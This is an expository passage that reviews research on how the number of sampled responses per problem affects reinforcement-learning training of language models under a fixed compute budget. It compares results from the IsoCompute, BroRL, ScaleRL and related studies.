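| 2,048 | 8 | 64 | 16,384 | 22 |
| 32 | 512 | 64 | 16,384 | 0.34 |

In the last row, training ends with two-thirds of the problems never attempted. If every problem kept a pass rate of 0.05, each row would produce about 52,000 correct responses. With n at 8, about 44,000 groups (34%) would be mixed. With n at 512, practically all 2,048 groups would be mixed. For the same budget, a larger n therefore yields no more correct responses, but the updates are fewer and more accurate.

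### Design

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off by training policies with GRPO at many settings, using about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. They ran the main experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and checked the trend on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The IsoCompute experiments use two training sets, built by sampling 16 responses to each problem from the main model. The easy set has 6,000 problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.6. The hard set has 5,000 problems with at most one correct response in 16. Each set comes with 300 held-out problems, and the validation score is the average accuracy over four responses to each.

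The researchers doubled n repeatedly from 8 to 2,048 and the number of problems per step from 32 to 1,024. They capped the responses per step at 65,536 on the easy set and 16,384 on the hard set, so n could reach 2,048 only on the easy set with 32 problems per step. On the hard set, n could reach 512 with 32 problems per step but only 16 with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the cap is why the best n seemed to level off at 16 with 1,024 problems per step.

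Runs with many responses per problem take few steps, so each step has to move the policy further. The researchers made the learning rate proportional to the square root of the number of responses per step, after finding that training was slower with a constant rate and unstable with a rate proportional to the number of responses. With 32 problems per step, going from 8 to 512 responses per problem raises the learning rate eightfold.

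The two sets also needed different training recipes. On the easy set, Cheng and colleagues used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. On the hard set, they removed both terms because the terms made training unstable. Differences between the sets could partly come from the recipe, although the researchers report that their trends hold with either recipe as long as training stays stable.

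For each number of responses per problem (n), the IsoCompute experiments plotted the validation score against the total number of responses, kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. The best n for a given budget is the one whose curve is highest at that budget. Keeping only record scores favors lucky measurements, so the exact points where the curves cross are less reliable than the general trend.

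### The best n rises and then levels off

With few responses per problem (a small n), the score rose quickly and then stopped improving, while with a larger n it rose more slowly but for longer. The best n therefore grew with the budget. On the easy set it levelled off at about 512, and values up to 2,048 gave no further improvement. On the hard set it levelled off earlier, and an n of 512 gave a lower final score than smaller values did.

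The best n also depends on the size of the training set. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best n levelled off at 256, and the policy trained with 512 overfitted. At 32 problems per step, a policy goes through all 500 problems about every 16 steps. Sampling more responses per problem makes each update more accurate but doesn't add new problems.

The number of problems per step had less effect than n. On the easy set, varying n changed the validation score by 9.2%, and varying the number of problems changed it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the changes were 3.1% and 2.2%. The scores are based on 1,200 responses, which gives a standard error of up to 1.4 percentage points from sampling alone, so noise could account for much of both hard-set changes.

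Cheng and colleagues also held the total number of responses per step constant, as it would be for a trainer with a fixed number of processors, and varied the split between the number of problems and the number of responses per problem, n. On the easy set with 8,192 responses per step, short runs did best with many problems and a small n, and long runs did best with fewer problems and a larger n. On the hard set, the best split shifted back and forth as training continued.

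The figure of 512 is specific to one model and one set of problems. With the other two models, larger groups also beat groups of eight at high budgets, but on easy problems the validation score levelled off or fell at n = 128.

### Rare successes and average accuracy

It may seem odd that hard problems favour a smaller n, since their correct responses are so rare. Cheng and colleagues explain this by where the extra samples go. Two problems that could both belong to the hard set illustrate the point:

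| | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group at a pass rate of 0.05 | 96% | practically 100% |
| Chance of a mixed group at a pass rate of 0.0005 | 3% | 23% |
| Updates for 512 responses per problem | 8 | 1 |

Raising n from 64 to 512 adds almost nothing to the chance of a mixed group for the first problem, and all 512 responses to the second problem are still incorrect about three times in four. With n at 64, the trainer can update the policy eight times using the same number of responses. Those updates may raise the first problem's pass rate from 0.05 to a high level, which would add far more to average accuracy than a first correct response to the second problem.

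The smaller n doesn't reduce the chance of finding a correct response, provided that the pass rate stays the same. For the second problem, that chance is 23% with either eight groups of 64 or one group of 512.

The best n depends on the trainer's target. *Best@4* measures coverage, the share of problems where at least one of four responses is correct. *Worst@4* measures reliability, the share where all four are correct. Suppose one policy always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each half the time. Both average 50% accuracy. The first scores 50% on both metrics, while the second scores 94% on best@4 and 6% on worst@4.

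On the easy set, Cheng and colleagues found that worst@4 needed a larger n than best@4. This is likely because reliability depends on rare mistakes. Raising a pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99 raises the chance of four correct responses from 81% to 96%. At 0.99, a group of eight responses contains a mistake only 8% of the time, while a group of 512 nearly always does.

On the hard set the order was reversed, and best@4 needed the larger n. This was clearest on problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. There, larger groups kept improving best@4 at high budgets, but worst@4 was highest at n = 64. Someone training a policy to solve as many hard problems as possible at least once should therefore use larger groups than someone who wants the highest average accuracy.

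### Interference between problems

For a single problem, theory favours small groups at any budget. Cheng and colleagues consider a simple policy that has a separate parameter for each possible response. After t updates with n responses each, its distance from the best possible performance shrinks roughly as

A/(nt) + B/t,

where A reflects the noise in the updates and B does not depend on it. With a budget of C = nt responses, this equals A/C + Bn/C. Only the second term depends on n, and it is smallest at n = 1. More updates are then always better than larger groups.

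An experiment with language models had a similar result. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one problem at a time, using the checker's 1 or 0 directly as the training signal. With one response per update, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model needed about 200 updates before it solved a MATH problem every time. With four responses per update, it needed about 100 updates, which took about 400 responses instead of 200. Accuracy on the MATH test set was about the same, though five runs with the same settings differed by around ten points, which could hide a small benefit.

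The advantage of large groups must then come from training on many problems together. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to *interference*, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the policy worse at another. The original model solved each problem in the easy set 30% to 60% of the time, but some ended training with pass rates near zero. With groups of eight, many problems ended with pass rates near 1 and others near 0. With groups of 128 and the same total number of responses, the pass rates were more evenly spread. On the hard set, the larger groups left fewer problems unsolved.

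Small groups could make interference worse because they are more often unanimous. Suppose a step covers 32 problems, all with pass rates of 0.99. With eight responses per problem, only two or three groups are mixed on average, and those few problems set the direction of the whole update. AdamW's rescaling then enlarges the update. With 512 responses per problem, nearly all 32 problems contribute, so averaging is more likely to cancel a change that helps one problem and harms the others.

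This can't be the whole explanation. Each step covers only 32 of 6,000 problems, so more than 99% of the training set doesn't contribute to the update at any n. Including more problems per step would address this directly, but it made little difference on the easy set. The two sets of measurements are also hard to reconcile. Pushing pass rates to the extremes should help worst@4, but large groups gave the best worst@4 on the easy set at the largest budget. Both observations may be right, because the pass rates come from training problems at one intermediate budget and the scores come from validation problems at the largest.

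There is better evidence that problems of different difficulty interfere with each other. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the original model had failed 128 times, the policy became much worse at easy ones. Replacing half of the hard problems with easy ones largely prevented this and reduced accuracy on the hard ones only slightly.

They also tested whether large groups help by giving a more accurate baseline (the group mean). With 128 problems per step, they compared three settings: 64 responses per problem, 256 responses per problem, and a hybrid that computed advantages from 256 responses but trained on a random 64 of them. Groups of 256 did best, and the hybrid did no better than groups of 64, so a more accurate baseline does not explain the gain from larger groups. This fits Bay and Yearick's law for n. Under that law, 64 responses at a pass rate of 0.05 already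 come within about 5% of the large-group gradient.

The researchers attribute the gain to broader exploration, but the test doesn't separate that from the effect of a less noisy gradient. The hybrid differed from the best setting only in discarding three-quarters of its 256 responses per problem before the update. Training on all 256 gave the policy both more varied responses to learn from and a less noisy gradient.

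### BroRL: 512 responses after a plateau

The strongest case for very large groups comes from a model that had stopped improving with small ones. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for 3,000 steps with 16 responses per problem, about 25 million responses in total. It continued training one copy with 16 responses per problem and another with 512. Both runs used DAPO's filter, and the counts include the responses the filter discarded.

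| n | Problems per step | Extra steps | Responses | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | – | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 512 | 225 | 4.4 million | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 512 | 535 | 10.4 million | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 128 | 107 | 11.2 million | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 128 | 191 | 20.0 million | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

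The runs in the third and fourth rows used similar numbers of responses in total. The run with 512 responses per problem scored about 0.6 points higher on mathematics and code and 1.3 points higher on puzzles, after a fifth as many steps. It was still improving at the end, while the other run had levelled off or declined on two of the three tests.

The differences are small. The lead after about 140 hours was 0.33 percentage points across more than 10,000 test problems. This lead is statistically significant, but the significance test measures variation between problems and does not measure how much repeated training runs would differ.

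The run with the larger n also trained on eight times as many responses per step and had a learning rate 2.8 times as high. More responses per step might have helped even if n had stayed at 16 and the number of problems had increased instead, but Liu and colleagues report no such run. They also tested no values of n between 16 and 512, so 64 might have been enough.

The IsoCompute paper reports that 62% of the responses passed the filter at n = 512, compared with 41% at n = 16, and counts this as an improvement in data efficiency. But a group of 512 with a single correct response passes in full, even though most of its incorrect responses add little. Getting one mixed group took about 830 responses at n = 512 and 39 at n = 16.

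The evidence for the time saved is stronger. The processors generated 72.4 responses per second with n at 512 and 36.5 with n at 16. They can reuse the work of reading a problem across all its responses, and larger batches keep them busier. A large n is therefore more favourable under a budget set in hours than under one set in responses.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theory that treats an answer as a single token and splits the change in the total probability of correct answers into two parts, one due to sampled answers and one due to unsampled answers. Only the part due to unsampled answers can reduce that probability, and it shrinks as n grows because fewer answers go unsampled. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, some correct tokens lost probability when n was small, but none did when n was very large. A worked solution has hundreds of tokens and vastly more possible versions,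 so even 512 responses cover only a tiny fraction of them. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large difference between 16 and 512 responses in practice.

### Comparisons that found little benefit

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with groups of either five or 64 responses per problem. They first sampled 64 responses to each of a set of grade-school math problems written in the style of GSM8K, to sort the problems by difficulty. The easy set has 10,000 problems with at least 16 correct responses, and the hard set has 10,000 with at most eight. They trained on each set with both group sizes until accuracy stopped improving, then tested the policies on GSM8K.

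Both group sizes reached similar peaks. Groups of 64 needed fewer training examples, but groups of five needed less computation to reach a given accuracy early in training. As the runs got longer, groups of 64 caught up and in some cases overtook them. Small groups had the clearest advantage on the hard set when measured by the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

Bansal and colleagues used the same learning rate for both group sizes. Under the square-root rule, the runs with 64 responses per problem would have had a learning rate 3.6 times that of the runs with five, and might have needed fewer steps. Using the same rate therefore probably exaggerates the early advantage of groups of five, but it doesn't affect the finding that the two sizes had similar peaks.

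A much larger project varied n over a narrower range. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours developing a training recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and estimated its ceiling, the pass rate it would reach with unlimited training. One set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter model varied n while keeping 768 responses per step:

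| n | Problems per step | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 |

The ceilings show no trend, and repeated runs of the same recipe varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the split between problems and responses is a minor choice at this batch size, though they note that clearer differences might appear with 2,000 or more responses per step. Increasing the total batch from 768 to 2,048 had a larger effect, raising the estimated ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645.

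### Budget, data and metric

The size of the budget accounts for much of the disagreement. In the IsoCompute runs, small groups learned faster at first, but larger groups overtook them later. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern with groups of five and 64 responses. BroRL began at a point where small groups had already stopped helping. The ScaleRL runs were long, but they used at most 32 responses per problem. Their fourfold range of group sizes may be too narrow to reveal an effect that Cheng and colleagues measured over a much wider range.

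The training data also differed. The easy IsoCompute set contains only problems of medium difficulty, and its policies trained on each of them many times. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 problems and permanently removed any that the policy solved at least 90% of the time. This filter removes many of the problems on which a large group would mainly help by finding rare mistakes.

The limit seems to be lower for small training sets. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained models at Meta to detect violations of platform rules, often from only a few hundred examples. On one task, the score rose from 0.17 with eight responses per example to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another, it rose from 0.53 to 0.63 with 32 responses and then stayed about the same. A larger total batch also greatly improved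 the score on the first task, so if using more responses per example enlarged the batch in these runs, the larger batch may account for some of the gain.

Cheng and colleagues found that coverage on hard problems needed larger groups, while Bansal and colleagues found groups of five more efficient. These results conflict, but the two papers tested on different kinds of problems. The IsoCompute validation problems were as hard as the training problems, so covering more of them meant finding solutions that the original model almost never produced. Bansal and colleagues trained on hard problems but tested on all of GSM8K, where a policy can improve by getting better at problems it already solves sometimes. Their training problems were also not as hard, with pass rates of up to 12.5%. At a 12.5% pass rate, a group of five contains both correct and incorrect responses almost half the time.

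The IsoCompute experiments found the best n for a given budget among runs that kept n constant throughout. BroRL switched from 16 to 512 responses per problem partway through training, which worked better than staying at 16. Starting with a small n and increasing it later would be consistent with both results, but neither project compared such a schedule with the best constant n for the same total number of responses.
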